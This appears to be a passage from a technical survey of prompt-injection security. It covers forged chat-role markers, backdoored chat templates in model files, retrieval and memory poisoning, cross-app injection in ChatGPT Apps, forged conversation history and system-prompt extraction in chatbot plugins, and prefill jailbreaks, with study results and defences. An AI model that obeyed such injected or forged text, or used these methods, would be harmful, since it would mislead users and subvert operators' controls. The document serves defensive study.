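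A more thorough encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately and never produces a reserved token from the untrusted part. Zhan and colleagues built one and ran it on 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo, where it changed no tokens. This approach works only if the untrusted text can be identified, and in the hiring service, the developer's instructions and the CV are already in one string when the recruiter edits it. But that string shouldn't contain any chat markers, so the service can encode the entire message as ordinary text and let the chat template add the only reserved tokens.

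Protection against forged role markers has to be in the tokenizer. If a program splits the markers into ordinary tokens, converts those tokens back into text and then tokenizes the text normally, the markers become reserved tokens again.

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for other text that has a similar effect to the original markers. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each model and tested the best one on new cases. Its success rate was within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended attack's, depending on the model. On Llama, the defence reduced the original attack's success rate from about 98% to about 40%, but the best alternative spelling raised it to 92.2%. The defence is easy to apply and worth using against attackers who copy published markers, but a determined attacker can regain most of the lost success rate.

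### Style or the learned vector

Ye and colleagues concluded from their role probes that text gets its authority mainly from its style. Zhan and colleagues argue that a forged marker gets much of its authority from the reserved token's learned vector.

Changing the tokens without changing the text removed most of the successful attacks on three of Zhan and colleagues' four model families. It should have had little effect if style explained nearly everything. Style also can't easily explain why the best alternative spelling on Llama no longer looked like a chat template, while spellings that kept the look did much worse. The vector can't explain everything either. On Llama, half of the plaintext attacks succeeded without any markers, and Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning lost most of its effect when they rewrote it in ordinary prose.

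Part of the disagreement may come from the models tested. Ye and colleagues' probes covered a Qwen3 model, from the family in which the text of the markers mattered most, but no model from the three families with the large gaps. The experiments also differed. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine label around a passage and measured the model's internal state, while Zhan and colleagues changed the tokens of forged markers inside a tool result and measured the model's actions.

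A marker might signal that a new turn has begun, while the style of the text after it influences whose turn the model takes it to be. This would explain why switching the forged turn's label between "system" and "user" changed the gap by at most 3 points on Llama and Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap was 25 points smaller for a forged user turn. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

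A better test would vary style and marker type together. Researchers could write the same injected command in a user's style and in neutral prose, then put each version after forged markers that are either reserved or split, with equal token counts. They would run all four combinations on the models from both studies and measure attack success and the command's Userness. If style and labels affect the same internal features, as Ye and colleagues hold, reserved tokens should raise Userness, and this rise should account for the extra successful attacks. If success rises by 50 points but Userness stays the same, the reserved tokens must work in some other way.

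Even a close match would only be a correlation. To show causation, the researchers would also have to change the model's internal representation of the role without changing the tokens, and see whether its behaviour changes. Probe readings alone are too unreliable to settle the question. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the role probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model in an exploratory test and obtained AUC scores from 0.63 to 0.82.

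### Templates distributed with model files

An attacker who can replace a chat template doesn't have to imitate it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how many people run open-weight models from files in a format called GGUF, which stores the chat template next to the model's weights. The software that runs the model loads this template automatically. An attacker needs only ordinary file-editing tools to change it, and doesn't have to retrain the model or access the victim's computer.

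Chat templates are often written in Jinja, the same template language that caused problems in application code, and can contain conditions. Fogel (2025) showed in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that an attacker can use these conditions to hide instructions in a model file. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, the tampered template adds hidden instructions when the user's input contains a trigger phrase and otherwise behaves normally.

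Suppose the hiring service runs a downloaded model whose chat template adds an instruction to recommend any candidate who attended a particular college. The recruiter's text box wouldn't show the instruction, because the template runs after the recruiter finishes editing. A filter on the CV would find nothing wrong, and the model's weights would be unchanged. The encoder for untrusted text wouldn't help either, because the template can place the instruction in a real system message with real reserved tokens.

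Pillar Security first demonstrated the attack on one model and later took part in a study of 18 models and four programs for running them. NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk*, which draws on this research, reports that triggered templates reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and made models output the attacker's web addresses more than 90% of the time. These rates apply once someone has loaded a tampered file and don't measure how likely anyone is to come across one.

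The abstract of a talk at an OWASP conference (2026) describes a more direct use, in which a poisoned template got a coding agent to install the attacker's software package during an ordinary task. The package had the developer's privileges because the agent did. According to the abstract, Hugging Face's automated scans can miss a poisoned template because none of them checks the template.

There is little evidence on how common files with malicious chat templates are. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that hundreds of thousands of GGUF files are publicly available. *Canary*, an unsigned project page, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700, with no false positives. The claim of no false positives needs independent confirmation, and the count excludes any malicious templates the scan missed.

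*Canary* distinguishes hidden instructions from an older danger, in which a template escapes the template engine and runs code on the host computer. A sandbox can stop that code but not the hidden instructions, because adding text to the model's input is a chat template's normal job. A developer can instead compare the template with the original publisher's version, or supply a trusted template separately and ignore the one in the file. Inspecting the final input for a few ordinary requests is less reliable, because the hidden text appears only after the trigger.

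Some servers have also accepted templates from clients. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM that let a client use up the server's processor time or memory by submitting a Jinja template. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 October 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the flaw "Moderate" because the attacker needs authenticated access or the ability to supply templates. Another program or an employee with access to the model server might meet that condition, but a job applicant who can only upload a CV does not.

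Limiting the template's use of resources would prevent the outage, but a client could still submit a template with the role markers removed, which is the format mismatch attack that Jiang and colleagues described. The server should refuse templates from clients unless they have a good reason to choose their own. It should also check template settings before using them. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62426*, vLLM used some of the settings in a request before validating them, so a crafted request could block the server for long periods and delay other requests. Version 0.11.1 fixed this second flaw.

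## Retrieved documents, tool results and memory

The hiring service adds two policy passages to each prompt because the model doesn't know the employer's rules. The passages improve the verdicts, but they also let anyone who can edit the policy store write part of the model's input. Far more people, most of them strangers, can write part of the input to an assistant that reads web pages or email.

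Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attackers who instead place instructions in text the model will read, and named this indirect prompt injection. An attacker could publish a page that a search engine will find, contribute to a code repository, send an email to someone whose assistant reads it, or get a user to copy text from a website into a chatbot. The researchers found that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser followed instructions on whatever page the user had open, and warned that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory and remain there after the conversation ended. Their demonstrations used products from early 2023 and did not include success rates. Later studies have measured how often such attacks work.

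### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

A planted passage has no effect until the application selects it. In a typical system, an embedding model turns the query $Q$ and each stored text $T$ into lists of numbers, and the retriever scores how similar the two lists are:

$$S(Q, T) = \text{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)).$$

The application then adds the $k$ highest-scoring texts to the prompt. In the hiring service, $k$ is 2. The score measures a text's relevance and doesn't depend on who wrote it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the weakness these attacks exploit.

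In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must select the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question would score very well with the retriever but wouldn't suggest an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to promote the false answer.

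In the PoisonedRAG experiments, researchers planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker had no access to the retriever or the model, but did know the exact question. Five texts can be enough among millions because they compete only with the few genuine texts closest to the question. If an application retrieves five passages, the planted texts could fill every place.

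Most of these texts contained false claims, not injected instructions, but the two conditions apply to planted instructions as well. If $R$ means that the application retrieves the passage and $C$ means that the passage changes the answer as the attacker wants, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(R) \times P(C \mid R).$$

Suppose someone edits a policy passage to favour candidates from one recruitment agency. The service screens 1,000 applications from that agency and retrieves the passage for 300 of them, or 30%. The passage changes the verdict in 120 of those 300, or 40%, so the attack succeeds for 12% of all the agency's applications (0.3 × 0.4). If adding words that appear in most job descriptions raises the retrieval rate to 90%, the success rate rises to 36%, even though the passage still changes the verdict in only 40% of the cases where it is retrieved.

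The second factor has to be measured in cases where the application actually retrieved the passage, along with whatever else it retrieved. Zou and colleagues designed their texts to work when the model receives nothing else, reasoning that such texts are also more likely to work alongside other passages. That is sensible for designing an attack, but a test with only the planted text can overstate the danger. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied agents that use stored write-ups to solve security challenges. In one comparison, every model adopted the false claim when it had no other source. With normal retrieval, a single poisoned write-up could still change what an agent did, but the effect varied.

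### Which condition limits the attack

Recent studies disagree about which condition is harder to meet. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) calls retrieval the main bottleneck for indirect prompt injection. Its attack again combines a short trigger that gets the text retrieved with a separate part that can carry any instruction. The study tested the attack on 11 retrieval benchmarks and 8 embedding models. *Poisoned Playbooks*, by contrast, reports that when an attack failed, the agent had often received the false claim and rejected it.

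Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured both factors. They gave an agent a series of ordinary tasks in separate sessions and added one hostile instruction to a tool result in the first session. After each session a memory system saved what it considered useful, and before the next session it retrieved some of that material. The planted instruction could therefore affect later tasks only through memory. These are the results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

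| Memory system | Later tasks with the instruction retrieved | Followed, once retrieved | Followed, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Four of the systems have almost the same figure in the middle column, so the differences between them come from retrieval. Graphiti stored the instruction. In one banking example it kept an exact copy, but its search returned short facts about how things were related that left the instruction out.

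The researchers then had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction to suit each memory system. On A-MEM, retrieval hardly changed, but the rate at which the agent followed the retrieved instruction rose from 23.4% to 47.1%. On Letta, this rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. On Graphiti, retrieval stayed at about a third, and the overall rate rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%. Both sides of the disagreement can therefore be right about different systems. The attacker's main problem is persuading the model when the store returns almost everything relevant, and getting the instruction retrieved when the search is selective.

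An attack's chance of success is harder to estimate when an agent writes its own search queries. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) points out that success on one search doesn't guarantee success across all of an agent's searches. The agent might search again and find accurate information, or it might miss the planted text at first and retrieve it in a later search.

Success rates from different retrieval studies are also hard to compare. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reran PoisonedRAG and other attacks with one planted document per question and warns that its figures can't replace the original ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question but reports better results than earlier attacks.

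Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Architecture Matters* (2026) does not count responses that mention a false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best. They also found that a defence can itself introduce answers matching the attacker's target, which a single overall success rate hides.

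### Tool results and tool descriptions

A tool gives the model a description, which explains what the tool does and how to call it, and a result after each call. The tool's developer writes the description, but the result may contain text from anyone. For example, an email search tool built by an honest developer will return an attacker's message if it matches the search.

A hostile tool description has to come from a dishonest developer or someone who has taken over the developer's server, but it can affect the model more often than a hostile result can. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the application must resend the conversation and the tool definitions each time, as *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) explains in its formal model of an agent. The description is therefore in the model's input from the first call, while a hostile result enters only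 after the agent has called the tool.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 Thinking would follow instructions placed in tool results and tool descriptions. The model followed none of the several versions placed in the structured data that a tool returned, but instructions in a tool's description did influence it. This test covered one model and reported no success rates. A plausible reason for the difference is that providers train models to ignore commands in tool results, whereas a description is supposed to tell the model how to use the tool. A developer can read a description before approving it and check later that it hasn't changed, but tool results differ on every call.

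Resistance also varies between models. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models on ten kinds of application, using attacks from a crowdsourced collection of 194,331. They counted hostile documents, hostile websites and poisoned tool definitions as indirect attacks. Models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not. However, Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning did not help Qwen3-8B resist attacks that used split role markers.

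### One app writing into another app's context

Wang and colleagues' main experiment concerns ChatGPT Apps, third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched the platform in October 2025, and its directory grew from 122 apps that December to 888 by May 2026. Apps connected to the same conversation share its context, so a user can ask the model to find a flight with one app and put it in a calendar with another. Text from one app can therefore also affect how the model uses the other.

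The researchers built a hostile app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that searches for hotels. In the first attack, the user asks for viewpoints in Tokyo. The hostile app returns a genuine list, but it also uses a documented function to send the model a follow-up message saying that the user is actually going to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. When the user later asks for hotels, the model passes Osaka to the hotel app, which correctly returns hotels there. The user will probably blame the hotel app for the mistake. In the second attack, the message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

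Wang and colleagues found that both attacks worked on all six models they tried (o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), though GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The hostile app could not call the hotel app's tools itself, but the model could, so the app used the model as a confused deputy in David C's sense.

Wang and colleagues report their results only as ticks. They ran several sessions for each model and attack but don't say how many, or how often the attack failed, so readers can't tell an attack that always works from one that works occasionally. They also used their own unpublished apps, whereas a real attacker would need to get a malicious app through OpenAI's review and persuade people to connect it. The review might not catch much, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its own server after approval.

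The same function accepted two settings that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention. One gave the message system priority, and the other hid it from the user. The attacks worked without either setting, and the researchers found no third-party app using them in the code they could analyse. They reported the problem in March 2026. OpenAI classed it as out of scope for its bug bounty, and the settings still worked in May. OpenAI could remove them without losing any documented feature, but removing the whole function would break some of the 75 apps that use it and would still leave tool descriptions as a way into the shared context.

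### Memory and later sessions

Text in a shared conversation can do harm only until the conversation ends, unless the assistant saves it to memory. An assistant that saves a planted instruction as a user preference may apply it in new conversations long after the original document is gone, so an attacker needs to get it saved only once.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studied an attacker who controls one document that the user gives to an assistant. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The study used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The memory concerned preferences, beliefs or conversation in 500 of them and actions with tools in the other 200.

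They measured three stages separately: whether the assistant saved the memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether it then changed what the assistant did. For the last two stages, they put the false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. These are the results for memories about actions, when the model managed its own memory and the later request was on a related topic:

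| Model | Saved | Retrieved later | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first stage, though it was much less resistant to false preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them. It still acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved. When the later request was on an unrelated topic, the retrieval rate across the six models fell to 13–18%, and the rate of use after retrieval fell to 6–17%.

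Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, but the highest complete success rate Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model on these tasks is 66%. The stages probably aren't independent. For instance, the memories easiest to get saved may not be the most likely to change an action. Some assistants also skip the retrieval stage by putting every stored memory into the context, which makes the retrieval rate 100%.

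The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the false memory in 24 cases. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the test confirms that the problem exists in real products but gives little evidence of how common it is.

In longer experiments, Yang and colleagues measured the effects of a planted instruction after it had been saved to memory. On Letta, the instruction affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of task sequences, so the harm was concentrated in a few sequences that went wrong repeatedly. On A-MEM, it affected at least one later task in 45.7% of sequences. An agent that acted on the instruction sometimes saved a record of having done so, and later sessions could retrieve that record as well as the original.

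According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack on agents that search the web worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that deletes duplicates would stop it. Yang and colleagues planted their instruction only once, so deleting duplicates wouldn't have kept the agent from saving it.

A memory that already holds a lot is harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system and none on Letta. But on Memora, it affected at least one task in 45.2% of sequences. Memora and A-MEM had the highest rates of harm in this test and were also the best at answering questions about the genuine history. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the conclusion of *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026)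 that saving and retrieving more helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### Whether the role changes the harm

A developer can put the same passage in a system message, a user message or a tool result. Models are supposed to give these decreasing authority, in that order, so an instruction planted in the passage should do the most harm in a system message and the least in a tool result. The evidence mostly supports this, but the size of the effect is unclear.

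Wang and colleagues report a clear difference between messages sent at system priority and ordinary follow-up messages, in the expected direction, but give no figures. Their other results are harder to interpret. According to their tables, GPT-5.5 received both the follow-up message and the structured tool result under the tool role but obeyed only the follow-up message. If the tables are right, something other than the role made the difference, perhaps the wording or the way ChatGPT presented the text. But their discussion of the same test says the follow-up message had the user role, which could explain the result.

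Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT and fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini. The set-ups also differed in how they displayed documents, how the memory tool worked and where they marked the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the role either. Ye and colleagues changed only the role label in one test, but that test measured the models' internal states rather than how often an attack worked.

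In the hiring service, the two policy passages are in the user message with the CV, so the model cannot use the message's role to tell the employer's rules from the applicant's claims. Moving the passages to the system message would separate them from the CV, but would also give the highest authority to anyone who can edit the policy store. Putting them in a tool result is safer if the store has been tampered with, but a model trained to ignore commands in tool results might also ignore legitimate instructions in the policy, such as a rule against penalising career gaps.

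The developer could put a few rules that apply to every candidate in the system message, as fixed text that changes only after someone reviews it. The service could then retrieve background information, such as the meaning of a job grade, and supply it as a tool result. This reduces what an attacker gains by editing the store, because the model no longer has to follow instructions from it.

### Who can edit a curated source

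The hiring service is safer because it retrieves only from the employer's own documents, not from the open web. The employer knows who its HR staff are, can limit their access and can find out who made a change, none of which is possible with a random website.

But anyone who can edit a curated source can also plant an attack in it. Zou and colleagues name company insiders as possible attackers on private databases. For a collection built from Wikipedia, they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the documents. The policy store might also take in text from people who aren't recognized as its editors. An HR officer may paste in guidance from a law firm's website, or a program may copy files every night from a shared folder that contractors can use. An assistant's memory can be attacked even though only the assistant writes to it. Pulipaka and colleagues'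 attacker needed only to supply a document.

An attacker can also compromise retrieval without editing the stored documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* describes a tampered retriever model that repeatedly selects a document of the attacker's choice or hides useful evidence. A developer who downloads a retriever therefore has to trust its publisher as well as the people who can edit the documents.

Even if no one has tampered with the documents or the retriever, the service can retrieve the wrong passages if it builds its search query from the CV. An applicant for a nursing job could fill the CV with phrases about internal transfers. The service might then retrieve a genuine policy that waives licence checks for existing staff instead of the one that requires them for new recruits. Building the query from the job description would prevent this, because the applicant doesn't write it.

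## Model inputs that users can edit

The hiring service's text box lets the recruiter rewrite the whole prompt. Many applications have no such box, but their model inputs are just as easy to edit. A web page runs on the user's computer, so the user controls every value the page sends, including those it never displays. Anyone can use the browser's developer tools to copy a request, change it and send it again. If the server builds the model's input from those values, the user can edit that input.

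### What a client may be able to set

| Input | What the model treats it as | What an edit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's current request | Replace the developer's wording, if the filled template passes through the browser |
| Earlier messages | A true record, including the model's own replies | Invent an agreement that the assistant never made |
| Role labels | A correct statement of whose text each message is | Give a user's text the developer's authority |
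| System text | The developer's instructions | Add or replace rules |
| Start of the answer | Words the model has already written | Commit the model to an answer in advance |
| Output schema | The format the developer's program needs | Remove an answer from the options |
| Prompt carried in a link | A request the user chose to make | Make a request in someone else's name |

The model can't check any of this, because it receives only the finished sequence of tokens.

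The output schema is the specification of the fields and values that an answer may contain. In the hiring service, the field for the verdict accepts "advance" or "reject". Some model services enforce a schema while the model writes, by ruling out every token that would break it. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows at step $t$, each allowed token gets the probability

$$P'(y_t) = \frac{P(y_t)}{\sum_{a \in A_t} P(a)},$$

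and every other token gets zero. Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 95% and "advance" 5%, and each is a single token. If someone deletes "reject" from the schema, the probability of "advance" becomes 0.05 / 0.05, or 100%. The CV and the developer's instructions no longer have any effect on the verdict, and the answer is still valid JSON.

A schema also often includes a sentence describing each field. If the service passes these descriptions to the model, a client who can edit them can insert instructions. The simplest fix is to keep the schema on the server. If customers need different fields, the server can let them choose from a fixed list.

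### Three people who might edit the input

Suppose a job seeker uses a private assistant to polish a cover letter. The assistant's last draft is too formal, so she rewrites it in the conversation record and continues from there. She has forged an assistant message, but the edit affects only her own letter, and she could have gotten the same result by asking for it. Blocking this edit would make the application less useful and no safer. Cai and colleagues designed their prototype around edits of this kind. Forging the record to get content that safety training forbids is different, because it may put people outside the conversation at risk.

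A visitor to an online shop could edit the conversation record so that the shop's assistant seems to have promised a 50% discount, then ask it to apply the discount. The visitor could also use the assistant for free coding help, with the shop paying for every answer. The operator therefore has good reason to control what visitors can set.

In the third case, an applicant emails the recruiter a link to the hiring service. The link leads to the real site, but the end of the address contains text that the page copies into the prompt box and submits at once. The request comes from the recruiter's browser with the recruiter's login, so the server records it as the recruiter's. The "user" label correctly identifies the channel, but the applicant wrote the text, so this is an indirect prompt injection.

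This attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another. The usual defence is a secret token that the server places in its own pages, where other sites can't read it. The token doesn't stop the applicant's link, because the service's own page submits the text and includes the token. Instead, the page should fill the box and wait for the recruiter to submit the text. Recruiters in a hurry may submit it without reading it, so the service should also ask for confirmation before it sends an email or changes the database in response to such a request.

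### Why a stateless interface invites forged history

Because a model keeps nothing between calls, many providers have developers store the conversation. The developer's server sends the full list of messages, each with a role, and the provider's interface accepts the list as given. This kind of interface, called stateless, is cheap to run because any of the provider's machines can answer any request without looking up earlier ones. It also lets developers shorten or correct a conversation.

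This is reasonable if the developer's server keeps the list. It becomes a problem if the browser keeps it, because the server then has no record of its own to compare with what the browser sends back.

Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) showed in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* that an attacker needs little skill when an interface accepts conversation history from the user. In their Context Compliance Attack, the attacker invents an earlier assistant reply that discusses a forbidden subject and offers to give details, then sends a message accepting the offer. They tested the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, made five attempts at each task, and counted a task as successful if any attempt worked. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted every task. Most successes came on the first attempt.

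The models date from early 2025 or before. The paper doesn't report how often they did the same tasks when asked directly, and some of the tasks are mild, such as a profane rant about inflation. Some of the attacks might therefore have succeeded without the forged history.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, start from the observation that the same message $x$ can get a different answer after a different history, or

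$$P(y \mid H, x) \neq P(y \mid H', x).$$

Users who call a model through its API can set the earlier assistant replies themselves, while users of an ordinary chat page usually have to imitate the role markers inside a message. With up to ten queries per request, the better of two attack methods succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 82% of those to GPT-4o. One method puts an agreeable opening into a forged earlier reply and asks the model to continue it. An attacker can therefore get something close to a prefill from an interface that rejects prefills but accepts forged history.

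### Forged history on public websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin, a ready-made component that passes visitors' messages to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found traces of them on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, they found a chatbot that answered on 125.

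Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites in the 2024 archive, kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking it. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. One plugin also exposed the site's OpenAI access key in the browser, so a visitor could copy the key and write the model's entire input at the owner's expense.

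The researchers tried to extract the system prompt from 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. In total, 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%) leaked their instructions. The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions to a model. Plausible instructions that a chatbot made up would also have counted.

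Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. By December the makers of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its server, which fixed the flaw on about half of the 8,000 sites. The makers of the second most popular plugin replied that some of its workflows depend on being able to modify messages, so they added a warning to the logs but left the flaw in place. The other six plugins had not been fixed when the paper appeared.

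### How much the forged role adds

The sites in the live test differed in other ways besides the role, so Kaya and colleagues couldn't isolate its effect. They therefore built their own chatbot, a sales assistant for a brand of water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In three separate attacks, they tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write computer code, or misuse a tool by posting the attacker's web address to a company-wide staff channel. They put the attacker's instruction in either an ordinary user message or a forged assistant or system message.

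The researchers also varied the developer's system prompt. The loose version described the sales role without setting firm limits, and resembled the prompts of 36% of the chatbots whose prompts they had extracted. The hardened version forbade tasks outside that role, and resembled the prompts of 33%. A third version also explicitly forbade coding.

Anthropic's and Google's interfaces accept only one system message, so the researchers could test forged system messages only on the five OpenAI models. The table covers those five, and each figure is based on 50 runs.

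| Attack | System prompt | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened, no coding | 0% | 32% | 60% |
| Write code | Loose | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Write code | Hardened | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Write code | Hardened, no coding | 0% | 0% | 24% |
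| Misuse the tool | Loose | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| Misuse the tool | Hardened | 0% | 34% | 40% |
| Misuse the tool | Hardened, no coding | 2% | 36% | 60% |

Attacks almost never worked on these models when sent in an ordinary user message, but the same attacks often worked once the visitor could forge a role. Stricter system prompts made the request for code much less likely to succeed, especially when they mentioned coding, but a forged system message still succeeded in about a quarter of runs.

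Stricter prompts didn't protect the tool, and misuse through a forged system message rose from 30% to 60%. The rise came from GPT-4o, which went from no successes in ten runs to ten, and GPT-4.1, which went from one to ten. This shows that a rule about which tasks to accept may not protect a tool, but it is too little evidence to say that hardening a prompt makes tools less safe. When the researchers had a model add specific rules to the tool's own instructions, attack success fell by 40% to 75%.

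The other providers' models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the instruction was in a user message, but misused it in all ten runs when the instruction was in a forged assistant message, whichever system prompt the model had. Google's three models misused the tool every time the instruction was in an ordinary user message, so forging a message gained the attacker nothing. Kaya and colleagues put the overall gain from forged history at three to eight times, but the gain for a particular chatbot could be far larger or zero.

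Instruction-hierarchy training teaches models to rank system messages above user messages. Kaya and colleagues suggest that forged roles defeat this training because it included no examples of them. A simpler possible explanation is that a model trained to obey system messages also obeys forged ones. If so, better training of this kind could make a forged label more useful to an attacker, and more training can't fix the problem while the application lets visitors choose the label.

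The attacks were fairly simple. For each goal, the researchers wrote five versions of the instruction and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. A persistent attacker who adapted the wording to one chatbot might do better, including with attacks sent as ordinary user messages.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's input

Visitors can also edit a chatbot's input by posting on the website. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from a site's pages to give the chatbot facts about products, but none of the fifteen separated the shop's text from customers' posts.

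Kaya and colleagues checked whether real shops were already exposed, without planting anything. They picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin and found customer reviews on the product pages of 36. When they asked those shops' chatbots about complaints in the reviews, 13 chatbots, or 13% of the full sample, answered with details that only the reviews contained. The true share could be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. It could also differ for other plugins.

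The plugins gave this text more authority than it should have. Seven put it in a system message, four in an assistant message and three in a user message. Only one used a tool result, the role that providers intend for outside material. (For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot.)

They tested the effect of this choice with a hostile review on a product page. The review was meant to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results when an honest customer asked about the product. The table gives the attack's average success over all 11 models. In the last column, the chatbot had the hardened prompt and the plugin put tags around the collected text.

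| Where the collected text went | Loose prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the developer's system message | 41% | 30% |
| Separate user message | 31% | 31% |
| Separate assistant message | 15% | 21% |
| Tool result | 13% | 9% |

This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer on whether a passage's role changes the harm it can do, because the researchers put the same review under different roles and measured what the chatbot did. Putting the review in a tool result was safest. On Claude Sonnet 4, with the loose prompt and no tags, the attack worked in nine of ten runs when the plugin added the review to the system message and in one of ten when it used a tool result.

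The rest of the ranking doesn't follow the intended order of authority, since a user message did about as much harm as the system message. The separate messages came after the customer's question, so a hostile review in the user role appeared to be the user's latest message, which may be why it worked so well.

Plugin makers could leave customers' text out of the model's input altogether. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that uses a model to find where visitors' text appears on a page. On ten shops it found the right parts with one false alarm, and it cost about five cents a page. The researchers told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted on it.

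### Writing the start of the model's answer

Developers can use prefills for ordinary purposes such as controlling the format of an answer. The hiring service could start every answer with an opening brace so that the model continues with JSON instead of a polite introduction. Letting the client write the prefill is dangerous because the client can supply the JSON up to and including the verdict, and the model will then write reasons for that verdict instead of reaching its own.

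A prefill can also get past safety training. A model normally chooses the first token of its answer after reading the request $x$. With a prefill of $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, it chooses only from the next position onward:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse at the beginning of its answer to a harmful request. If the answer opens by agreeing to help, a refusal follows less naturally.

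In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test of prefill attacks so far. They tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models, using 179 harmful requests that mostly concerned weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges agreed that the answer gave substantial help. If the attacker could try five versions of every kind of opening, nearly every model gave harmful help on close to 100% of the requests. The most resistant of the large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, did so on 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

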